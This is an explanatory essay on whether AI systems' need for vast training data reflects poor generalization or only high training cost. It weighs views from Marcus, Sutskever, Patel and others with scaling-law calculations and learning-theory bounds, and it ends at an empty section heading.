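# Does needing vast training data show that an AI system generalizes poorly, or only that it is expensive to train?

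## The two views and what each predicts

Deep learning systems, a type of artificial intelligence (AI), learn from examples how to turn an input into an output, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. They include chatbots, image recognizers and the software that steers driverless cars. Researchers agree that these systems need far more examples than a person does to reach a given level of skill, but disagree about what this means. Some infer that the systems rely on stored patterns and will fail when they meet something new, however much data their makers add. Others think the data is a one-time training expense, after which the system can be as general as any other.

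### How these systems learn

Deep learning uses neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, example after example, until the network tends to give the right output. Developers then score the network on test data, which they kept out of training.

A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, is trained in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the score is used to adjust the weights. In-context learning happens after training, when the model learns a new task from material in the prompt, the text a user gives it, with no change to its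 weights.

Sample efficiency is a measure of how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A learner that needs a lot is called sample-inefficient, or data-hungry. Total sample efficiency counts all the data since the learner started from nothing, while marginal sample efficiency counts only the extra data an already trained learner needs to learn one new skill.

Suppose a supermarket chain trains a network to recognize fruit at the till, using photographs from its own shops. New photographs from those shops are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same source as the training data. A photograph of fruit in a string bag at a street market at dusk is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the difference between the two sources is a distribution shift. The network may do well in the shops by learning a shortcut, which is a rule that works on the training distribution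 but fails elsewhere. For example, if the shops always put organic bananas on a purple tray, the network can learn to recognize the tray. It can also store particular pictures together with their labels, which is memorization.

The chain can remedy this by photographing a few thousand market stalls and training the network again. That improves coverage, the share of real situations that the training data represent, and the market at dusk is now in-distribution. The network is more useful, but not necessarily better at handling unfamiliar situations. Much of the dispute is about whether adding data ever does more than improve coverage.

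### The deficit view

The deficit view holds that data hunger shows a system relies on memorized patterns and will therefore stay weak outside its training distribution. In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, put data hunger at the top of a list of ten weaknesses of the networks of the day. He compared the networks with people who hear a made-up word. Someone told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 and under 21 can say at once whether they have one. Networks in 2018 could not learn from a definition at all, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

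Marcus tied this need for data to a distinction between interpolation, which fills in answers between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. He argued that networks interpolate, so they need a great many training examples, and they need the test cases to resemble those examples. He could point to systems that did worse once researchers changed the test. DeepMind's game-playing systems matched or beat people at many Atari games, but researchers at the company Vicarious found that one such system failed at the brick-breaking game Breakout once they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into the passages of a reading test, the mean accuracy of sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

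Language models now pass the schmister test, because they need only a definition in the prompt. Marcus objected that data are never infinite, but he conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Later critics tend not to concede this.

Much of the argument depends on what "interpolation" means, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets out two meanings. In the geometric one, a network interpolates when the new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, meaning it is a weighted average of them with no negative weights. A photograph of many thousand pixels almost never meets that condition, so by this standard networks extrapolate all the time, often successfully. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher, suggested a looser standard in 2019. Natural data occupy only a thin, structured region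 of all possible pixel patterns, a "latent manifold", and a network interpolates when it moves between known points along that region. By this standard, most apparent extrapolation is interpolation, and networks probably do badly only once an input leaves the manifold. This version of the deficit view is compatible with everything that chatbots do. But nobody can specify the manifold of human writing in advance, so a defender of the view can always attribute a surprising success to interpolation after the fact.

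The best-known recent statement of the deficit view comes from Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental point. He was trying to explain why models do well on hard evaluations but may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when told about the second. He attributed part of this mismatch to company staff designing RL tasks with published evaluations in mind, and weak generalization would explain the rest.

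Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first, only more so. The comparison is persuasive because success after 100 hours is stronger evidence of a talent that will show up elsewhere than success after 10,000 hours. But long practice doesn't count against talent, since the most gifted student in the country might also practise that much. On this reading, a high score after vast training is little evidence of how well a model generalizes, and Sutskever needs other evidence to conclude that it generalizes poorly.

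Part of that evidence is Sutskever's argument from mathematics and coding. People might learn quickly because evolution has given them a good prior, or inductive bias, meaning what a learner favours before it sees any data. Sutskever finds this plausible for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming hardly existed until recently. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, he reasons, they probably have a better method of learning and rely less on a complicated prior. He declined to say what the method might be, and acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think.

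Three days after the interview appeared, The Decoder updated *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) with a clarification Sutskever had posted on X. He wrote that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing. In the interview, he had told Patel that AI companies could earn enormous revenue even if their current approach levelled off, and that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away. He also suggested that the difficulty of getting an AI system to learn and pursue human values (alignment) may be a case of unreliable generalization.

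### The cost view

On the cost view, needing vast data makes training expensive, but a system can learn inefficiently and still generalize well. Patel made the economic case for this view in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He accepts that the data gap between models and people is close to a million-fold for language, and he doubts that developers have done much to shrink it. He thinks most of the recent progress came from more and better data, including worked examples that companies buy from hundreds of human experts for each skill. Then he asks "so what?" A person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before they could program would be a hopeless investment, because they have one lifetime and can work on only one project at a time. A model's makers train it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

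Patel argues that developers can bring common tasks into the training distribution and profit from doing so, but he does not claim that the resulting model handles other tasks well. He doubts that present systems can do work far from their training data, and he counts much of software engineering as such work. He therefore sides with the cost view on price, but his position on generality is quite close to Sutskever's.

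Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei*) that the gap in data needs between models and people is a "genuine puzzle" but probably doesn't matter. He bases this on what he saw with two early language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary text, and getting better at that text did little for its performance on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sweep of the internet and began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. Amodei expects RL to generalize in the same way as its tasks become more varied. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since a network starts from random weights and has to learn what people inherit.

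Patel asked why companies build RL tasks to teach models particular office programs if models learn so well on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic aims for variety and isn't trying to cover every skill. He runs a company that sells such models, and the GPT-2 story is a recollection, so his account is weak evidence by itself. But it makes the cost view testable, because it implies that general rules come from variety in the data more than from quantity.

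Samuel Knoche (2026) offers a third defence, which is to question the gap itself. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, he attributes most of it to priors, model size and unfair comparison. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours brings nearly two decades of seeing and moving to the first lesson, while the network starts from nothing. Larger networks also need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps fifteen times the number of weights in the largest models if one synapse counts as one weight. Patel rejects the explanation from size because he calculates, from a standard scaling formula, that even unlimited weights would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of ten.

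Knoche's material on priors bears on Sutskever's argument from mathematics and coding. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues had people play an unfamiliar platform game and then disguised the things that players normally recognize. They turned meaningful objects into plain blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, and rotated the screen so that gravity pulled sideways. When the main visual cues for objects were masked together, the time people needed rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and their exploration became close to random. Video games are as recent as computer code, but people learn them fast largely because they contain things players already know from the world, such as ladders, keys and falling. People may therefore rely on old priors even in a new domain, and mathematics may be similar. Knoche's argument also requires that a network with human priors would learn as fast as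 a human, which the experiment does not show.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Knoche criticizes, replied in the comments. Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare thirty hours of lessons with a driverless car's entire training. But he argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years roaming virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the car companies did. Knoche conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but gave 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system, with about two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. Byrnes has the stronger argument about learning speed, because he holds prior experience fixed. He identifies a lack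 of fast learning, which doesn't settle whether a network that has finished its slow learning will fail in new situations.

### Three claims inside the deficit view

The deficit view combines three claims, each of which could be false on its own. The shared-cause claim is that whatever makes a network need so much data also makes it perform badly on out-of-distribution inputs. The no-repair claim is that more data will not remove this fault. The ceiling claim is that the fault limits what the system can do.

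In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposes a mechanism for the shared-cause claim. Gwern conjectures that language models and brains make opposite trade-offs between variance, which is how much a learner's results depend on the particular examples it saw, and bias, which is the error that remains whichever examples it sees. Language models keep variance low, while brains keep bias low. On this hypothesis, training a very oversized network in large, fast steps on a small, diverse dataset would produce a learner that is both efficient and good at generalizing. That result would strongly support a shared cause. The shared-cause claim fails if a network needs a lot of data merely because it starts with no priors, and still ends up with a sound rule. Similarly, someone who works out the rules of chess by watching a thousand games without explanation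 has learned them very inefficiently, but knows the same rules as someone who read them in a booklet.

A recent argument for the no-repair claim comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. If they are right, no amount of data is sufficient. But the argument applies to every learner that stops learning, including one that needed very little data to begin with, so even if it is true, it does not show that needing vast data is a sign of poor generalization.

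Repair can also be narrow or broad. In the supermarket case, a narrow repair using photographs from street markets would fix the network only for street markets, and farm shops would need their own photographs. If the repair were broad, the network would, after training on enough different settings, recognize fruit in a setting that nobody had photographed. Marcus and Sutskever can accept any amount of narrow repair, but Amodei's position requires broad repair.

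The ceiling claim could be false even if the other two are true, because many tasks may require only wide coverage. Knoche argues that models could remain a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate jobs quickly, and that the gap is no durable barrier to dangerous capabilities. His argument relies partly on in-context learning. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or follow the conventions of an unfamiliar codebase within one session. Elsewhere he adds that such models with external memory could probably automate much of white-collar work without further changes to their weights.

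### What each view predicts

Neither camp has published a list of forecasts, so the predictions below follow from the simplest versions of the arguments above. Few people would agree with every prediction in either column. For example, someone who shares Patel's opinions could accept much of the deficit column and still expect systems that need vast training data to be enormously useful.

| Test | Deficit view predicts | Cost view predicts | Claim at stake |
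|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a cue that worked in training | Accuracy collapses, in large models as in small ones | Accuracy holds once the training data stop rewarding the cue | Shared cause |
| Reword or renumber familiar test questions | Scores fall steeply | Scores fall little | Shared cause |
| Compare efficient and data-hungry learners of equal ID accuracy | The hungry learner does worse OOD | Data use makes no consistent difference | Shared cause |
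| Add data, then test again under distribution shift | The gap between ID and OOD accuracy stays | The gap narrows | No repair |
| Widen the variety of training tasks | The network covers more cases and fails on the next new kind | Past some point it finds a rule that works on new kinds | No repair |
| Teach a trained model something new | It needs far more examples than a person | A few examples often suffice | No repair |
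| Set problems that nobody has solved | It succeeds only close to known work | It also succeeds where new ideas are necessary | Ceiling |
| Examine what a harmful task demands | Unfamiliar situations stop the system | Coverage and in-context learning carry it through | Ceiling |

The comparison between learners of equal in-distribution accuracy bears most directly on the dispute, because the learners differ only in how much data they needed to reach that accuracy. A bad result on any other line of evidence could have a cause unrelated to how much data the network used.

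## How to count the data a learner needs

Patel estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By age 16, the teenager has also spent some 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving and judging distances. Counting from birth instead of from the first lesson therefore increases the data needed for driving by a factor of several thousand. Anyone who compares people with machines must choose when to start the count, whether to include all sensory input or only language, and whether to include what a child inherits from evolution. The deficit view infers a weakness from the size of the gap between people and machines, so the inference depends on how its defenders count the data.

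### Language alone

Patel counts the words a person hears or reads, about 2,000 an hour and 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel rounds the ratio to a million, which only a model trained on 200 trillion tokens would reach. But a token is slightly shorter than a word. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word, which would lower all these ratios by about a quarter.

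Differences between people affect the count more. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford University, estimates that by age 20 a person has encountered between 30 million words, if the people around them talk little, and 400 million, if they read a lot. He adds that even a child at the low end can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

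| What the count includes | Person, by about age 20 | Ratio for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens | Ratio for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, little talk at home | 30 million words | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Language, Patel's average | 200 million words | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Language, keen reader | 400 million words | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| All the senses, one of Patel's higher values | 100 billion tokens | 100 | 1,000 |

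None of these ratios strictly measures sample efficiency, which requires comparing learners that perform equally well. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law and chemistry that most 18-year-olds could not. It is fairer to compare a skill that both acquire, such as syntax. Children process syntax much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) covers language models trained on 100 million words or fewer, and none consistently matched people on any test of syntax. On BLiMP, where a model must pick the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair, the best one scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

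So a gap remains at equal performance, but the size of a training set is a poor measure of it. *Reading Without a Reader* reports a BLiMP score of about 81% for a model trained on the equivalent of 230 billion words, about 20,000 times as much text as the smaller of those two training sets. The two papers may have run the test slightly differently, but a difference that large shows that developers can use far more text than a skill requires. The reported gap has also grown without any change in how quickly children learn. Frank put it at three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in 2023, and *Bridging the data gap between children and AI models* (Frank, 2025) put it at up to six.

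### Sight, hearing and touch

A child learns the word "cup" while seeing, holding and dropping cups, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out what a cup is from other words. If sensory experience counts as data, the human total is much larger. Patel accepts this and estimates the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. This estimate is uncertain because there is no agreed rate for converting a second of sight into tokens, and each moment of sight mostly repeats the one before.

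He answers that blind and deaf people miss much of this input and are as intelligent as anyone else. He estimates that deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense supplies the data that makes people quick learners, but weaker evidence that sensory data in general contributes little, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves around, and may learn in those ways much of what other children learn by looking.

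A better test is to give an animal and a network the same input. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tried to do this with chicks. In an earlier experiment, chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one, turning through 60 degrees on a screen. The chicks later recognized it from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded 80,000 images from the position of a simulated chick, and trained vision networks on them. The networks did as well as the chicks or better.

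However, to get an answer from each network, the researchers trained a final layer on 11,000 labelled images covering 11 of the 12 ranges of viewpoint, while the chicks had seen one range and had no labels. The experiment suggests that, for this one visual skill, much of the apparent gap comes from a difference in input, but it does not establish that the networks and the chicks learn equally fast.

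### Evolution and priors

Amodei argues that a network has to learn from data what people inherit. If so, a fair count would leave out much of pretraining. Patel answers this kind of argument by saying that the human genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained model. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. His figure for the genome is high compared with that in *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022), which puts the genome at about one gigabyte and a full list of the brain's connections at a petabyte, a million times more. Patel concludes that evolution probably set how people learn, including what counts as an error or a reward, and that the equivalent of training the weights still happens within a lifetime.

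The genome is too small for evolution to have stored the brain's connections in it one by one, but a short set of rules can specify a very large pattern. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that the genome holds a compressed plan for wiring the brain, and that animals learn fast because this wiring is already highly structured at birth. It attributes most animal behaviour to the genome rather than to clever learning. The genome limits how much information a child can inherit, but not how much ancestral experience went into selecting that information. Nobody has a good way to express that experience in tokens.

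It is unclear whether pretraining should be compared to childhood or to evolution. When Patel raised both comparisons in their November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that pretraining is an attempt to play both roles but closely resembles neither. He added that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it "much more deeply", a claim about generalization that counting data cannot settle.

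The best measurement of how much priors help comes from the video game experiment described earlier, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). Forty people finished a simple game in about a minute, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played the same game with the familiar pictures disguised, and needed two minutes and 6,500 presses. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million inputs for either version. Disguising the pictures therefore cut the human advantage in number of inputs from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

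In a larger game, with 120 players for each version, the researchers removed more cues. Players took an average of 1.8 minutes with everything visible, 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the objects, and 7.7 minutes when decoy blocks also hid where the objects were. When all the visual cues about objects were masked at once, players took 20 minutes and died 40 times on average, compared with about three deaths in the original. Many players gave up before the end, so the real slowdown may have been more than elevenfold.

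Priors clearly account for a large part of human speed in this game. The experiment cannot show that they account for all of it, because even in the 20-minute version players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The learning programs of the time could not solve the larger game at all, so there is no machine result to compare with the 20 minutes. The experiment also does not distinguish priors that evolved from those learned in childhood. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a primitive notion of objects at two months, but cannot distinguish a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months.

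The researchers also ran a small test in which thirty people played a game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in what looked like empty space. The players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The prior assumptions that help people learn ordinary games quickly made them do badly in this unusual one, so learning quickly doesn't guarantee coping with a new situation.

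### Whether a larger network would close the gap

The brain has far more synapses than any current model has weights, which may be part of the reason it needs less data. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) makes it possible to estimate how much of the gap size could explain:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β to the results of more than 400 trained models.

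A model is compute-optimal if its developers divided a fixed computing budget between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. The computing needed is roughly proportional to N times D, so making the network 1% larger means using about 1% less data. At the best division, a small swap of this kind changes nothing, which requires that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty. Now suppose that the network becomes unlimited. The size penalty disappears, and the loss stays the same if the data penalty grows by a factor of 1 + β/α to take its place. Since the data penalty varies with D raised to the power β, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

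(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give about 7. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with both exponents at about 0.353, also gives about 7.

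A model with unlimited weights could thus need only 1.2 to 1.4 trillion tokens to match a compute-optimal model trained on 10 trillion. That is still about 6,000 to 7,000 times the language a person encounters by adulthood. Patel rounds the reduction to a factor of ten and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the model starts out compute-optimal, but developers often train a small model for longer because it is cheaper to run. For a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of data for its size, the same formula gives a saving of about 29-fold. That is considerably more than Patel allows, but still leaves a gap of more than a thousandfold.

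The formula also treats the effects of network size and data as independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) showed that they interact, and that ignoring this produces errors when a network is very large or very small for its data. The corrected formula raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power, which changes only the constants in the calculation above. The conclusion still holds with the paper's fitted values, which give a saving of between 2.6 and 8.6. The older formula, fitted to the same training runs, gives up to 14.

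A more serious problem is that applying the formula to a brain means extrapolating far beyond the runs it was fitted to. A brain that meets 200 million words has hundreds of thousands of synapses for every word. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues could not fit had the fewest tokens per weight, but even they had far fewer weights per token than that. Their losses were unexpectedly high, which gives no reason to expect that huge networks will learn from very little text. But all these runs used similar networks and training methods, so the formula cannot rule out a different kind of learner that could. The formula also covers only loss on text like the training text, not performance out of distribution.

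### Total and marginal sample efficiency

Patel has another answer to the argument from evolution. Even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only make up for what people inherit, a model should then need little training to learn new skills, and he argues that it still needs a lot. AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. In reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would practise it once or twice.

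Marginal sample efficiency counts only the extra data a learner needs for a new skill, whereas total sample efficiency counts all the data it has learned from. The marginal count is a better way to compare people with models because both have already learned a great deal. But AI companies' data purchases may far exceed what a model needs to acquire a skill, because the companies are paying to make the skill reliable enough to sell. Models can also pick up some tasks from a few examples in the prompt.

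There is direct evidence that children learn more from each hour of language as they gain experience. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words used by 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. If every hour of language were equally useful, doubling a child's experience would double the odds that the child says a given word. In the model that fits the reports best, it multiplies those odds more than a thousandfold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Small language models that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children showed no such acceleration.

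Part of the children's improvement may come from their brains maturing, and these models were far too small to show what a leading model can do once trained. Still, the result shows a real difference in how children and these models build on earlier learning, which comparing total word counts would miss.

The deficit view holds only if marginal efficiency is poor, because it is a claim about how a trained system handles something new. A high data total may only mean that the system had to acquire its priors from scratch. An out-of-distribution test is the limiting case of marginal efficiency, in which the learner gets no extra data. Sutskever's comparison of two students is also about marginal efficiency, since he counts only the hours each spent on competitive programming. He credits the second student's quick success to an "it" factor that was there before the practice began. If models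 really need hundreds of experts per skill, that is more relevant evidence for the deficit view than the trillions of tokens they train on.

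## What learning theory lets one infer from the number of samples

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that relates the number of examples a learner gets to the errors it makes on new cases. Its standard results do not prove that a learner that needs a lot of data generalizes badly. Some theorems concern how many examples are enough, and others concern how far a rule's error can rise when the test cases change. The two kinds are not connected closely enough to support the deficit view.

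### How many examples are enough

Suppose the supermarket chain wants a rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a banana. Before looking at any data, its programmers fix a finite set of candidate rules, H, and assume that one of them is always right. The learner receives m labelled photographs and picks any rule in H that labels all m correctly. Call a rule bad if it would misclassify more than a fraction ε of new photographs. How large must m be for the learner to be unlikely to pick a bad rule?

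A bad rule gets a randomly drawn photograph right with a probability of less than 1 − ε. It therefore gets m independent photographs right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If |H| is the number of rules in H, there are at most |H| bad ones, so the probability that any of them gets through is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than a small number δ, and taking natural logarithms (ln), gives

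m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the highest error rate the chain will tolerate, and δ is the risk it accepts that an unlucky sample of photographs will lead it to choose a rule with a higher error rate. Researchers call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

Suppose ε = δ = 0.01, which means 99% confidence that the error is at most 1%. If every candidate rule can be written in 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, there are at most 2^1000 of them and ln|H| is about 693. The bound then gives about 70,000 examples. For rules of a million bits each, it gives about 69 million. Raising the confidence by cutting δ to one in a million adds fewer than 1,000 examples, while cutting the error rate ε to a tenth of its value multiplies the number of examples by about ten.

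Within its limits, this result favours the view that needing vast training data only makes a system expensive to train. A learner that chooses from a larger set of rules needs more examples, but once it has them it gets the same guarantee as a learner that chose from a small set. However, the bound gives a sufficient number of examples, and a learner may need far fewer, so one cannot infer the complexity of the rule a network found from the size of its training set.

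The more serious limit is that the calculation assumes the training photographs and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. If the new photographs come from a street market, a rule that passed every test in the shops could be wrong about all of them without contradicting the theorem. Even inside the shops, the guarantee covers only the average error, so a rule with a 1% error rate can fail every time on any kind of picture that makes up less than 1% of the source. The bound therefore doesn't address the deficit view's main claim, which is about cases from a different source.

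### What random labels showed about capacity

When rules have continuously adjustable numbers in them, H is infinite, and theorists usually measure its size by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the rules in H can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules of the form "ripe if softer than some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for one fruit, but no threshold can make the harder of two fruits ripe and the softer one unripe. For rules that accept fruit whose colour and softness both fall within chosen ranges, the dimension is 4. The number of examples needed for a PAC guarantee rises roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, and if the dimension is infinite, no number is enough to cover every possible source of data. The VC dimension, often called capacity, does not always follow the number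 of adjustable numbers in the rules. For example, a family of sine waves with a single adjustable number has infinite VC dimension.

For a while, it seemed that neural networks might generalize because their capacity was limited, so that even a network with millions of weights could learn only a modest range of rules in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that no rule connected the pictures to their labels. They then trained standard networks on these pictures with the usual settings.

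The networks fitted the random labels. Inception, an image recognizer with 1.65 million weights, matched 100% of the random labels in training and scored 9.78% on the test pictures, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored between 86% and 89% on the test. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger version fitted 95% of the random labels. Networks still fitted the training data when random pixels replaced the pictures, and random labels made training only slightly slower.

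A set of rules that can fit any labelling of the training pictures has too much capacity for the bounds to guarantee anything. If each of Inception's weights takes 32 bits, the network can express up to about 2^53,000,000 rules, and the finite bound would require some 3.7 billion pictures to guarantee 1% error. Yet on true labels it generalized from a collection of 60,000. Techniques that push a network towards simpler rules did not account for this, because test accuracy fell only from about 89% to 86% when Zhang and colleagues turned them off. The theorems are still true, but they guarantee success only when capacity is small and do not rule it out when capacity is large.

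These findings give both views some support. A network that can store its whole training set looks like the deficit view's memorizer, and a perfect training score is no evidence that it has found a rule. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes a similar point about the training process, which runs just as smoothly when there is nothing to learn. But Inception could not have stored the answers for test pictures it had never received, so the ability to memorize does not mean that a network does nothing else. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks memorized the false ones and still learned the pattern in the rest.

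Many theorists now explain such results by suggesting that, among all the settings of the weights that fit the data, ordinary training tends to reach a simple one. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the classical theorems used to support this explanation concern the capacity of a whole set of rules, not the simplicity of any one rule. A small set has a good guarantee of generalization even if every rule in it is complicated. Whether a single rule is simple depends on the language used to write it down, because one can always devise a language in which a long rule has a short name. The three know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual network to how well it generalizes.

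If they are right, no one can yet derive from a network's size and data use how well it will do on new cases, even cases from the same source. Part of the difficulty is that classical guarantees must hold for every conceivable source of data. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on the theory of neural networks, points out that an arbitrarily chosen rule for pictures the size of a handwritten digit would take more bits to specify than the observable universe contains, so no learner could acquire it. The tasks that people and networks do learn must therefore be highly structured, and the essay attributes this largely to the fact that they can be solved in small steps. How much data a learner needs then depends on how well its prior matches that structure.

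### When the test cases come from another source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for exactly the situation that the PAC guarantee excludes. A learner gets its labelled examples from a source S, such as the shops, and then has to work on a target T, such as the street market. For any rule h in the set H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S,T) + λ

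The left side is the rule's error rate on the target, and ε_S(h) is its error rate on the source. The term λ measures how well a single rule can work in both places. It is the lowest total that any rule in H achieves when its error rate in the shops is added to its error rate at the market. If "banana" meant a different fruit at the market, λ would be large and no amount of training in the shops could help.

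Any two rules in H disagree on some share of the shop photographs and some share of the market photographs. The remaining term, ½d(S,T), is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of rules in H. It matters because a learner may pick a rule that agrees with the best shared rule in the shops but disagrees with it at the market.

This also gives the proof. The chosen rule's error at the market is at most the best shared rule's error there plus the share of market photographs on which the two rules disagree. That share is at most ½d larger than the share of shop photographs on which they disagree, which is at most the sum of their error rates in the shops. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

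Suppose a network errs on 4% of shop photographs, ½d is 0.25 and λ is 0.03. The bound then guarantees an error rate of at most 32% at the market. However many more shop photographs the chain collects, the error on them can't fall below zero, so the guarantee can't fall below 28%. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound in which the number of source examples appears only in the term for the error due to learning from a sample, not in the terms for the change in inputs and the change in correct answers.

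This is the closest standard theory comes to the no-repair claim, and it supports only a narrow version, that more data from the same source does not improve the part of the guarantee that concerns the shift. But the bound is an upper limit, and a rule that recognizes bananas by their shape may do as well at the market as in the shops, however large ½d is. Data from elsewhere can also lower the limit. In Ben-David and colleagues' analysis, giving market photographs half the weight in training halves the combined penalty of ½d and λ, from 28 points to 14 in the example. Adding other settings changes the source, and with it the distance to any target. Neither calculation shows whether a network trained on many settings would work well in one that nobody had photographed.

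For large networks, the bound also has the problem that Zhang and colleagues exposed. A network that can fit any labelling has two settings of its weights that agree on every photograph in a sample from the shops and disagree on every photograph in a sample from the market. The estimate of ½d from those samples is then 1, which makes the bound worthless because no error rate exceeds 1. Nothing in the shop photographs favours either setting, so the learner's choice between them depends on its prior.

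The same bound provides the best theoretical argument for the shared-cause claim. A learner with a stronger prior chooses from a smaller set of rules, so it needs fewer examples. Fewer pairs of rules can also disagree at the market, so ½d is no larger and may be smaller. A good prior can therefore improve both sample efficiency and out-of-distribution performance. But if the prior excludes every rule that works in both places, λ is large. Whether efficiency and out-of-distribution success go together thus depends on which rules the prior favours, and in some results one occurs without the other.

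### A weak prior costs samples

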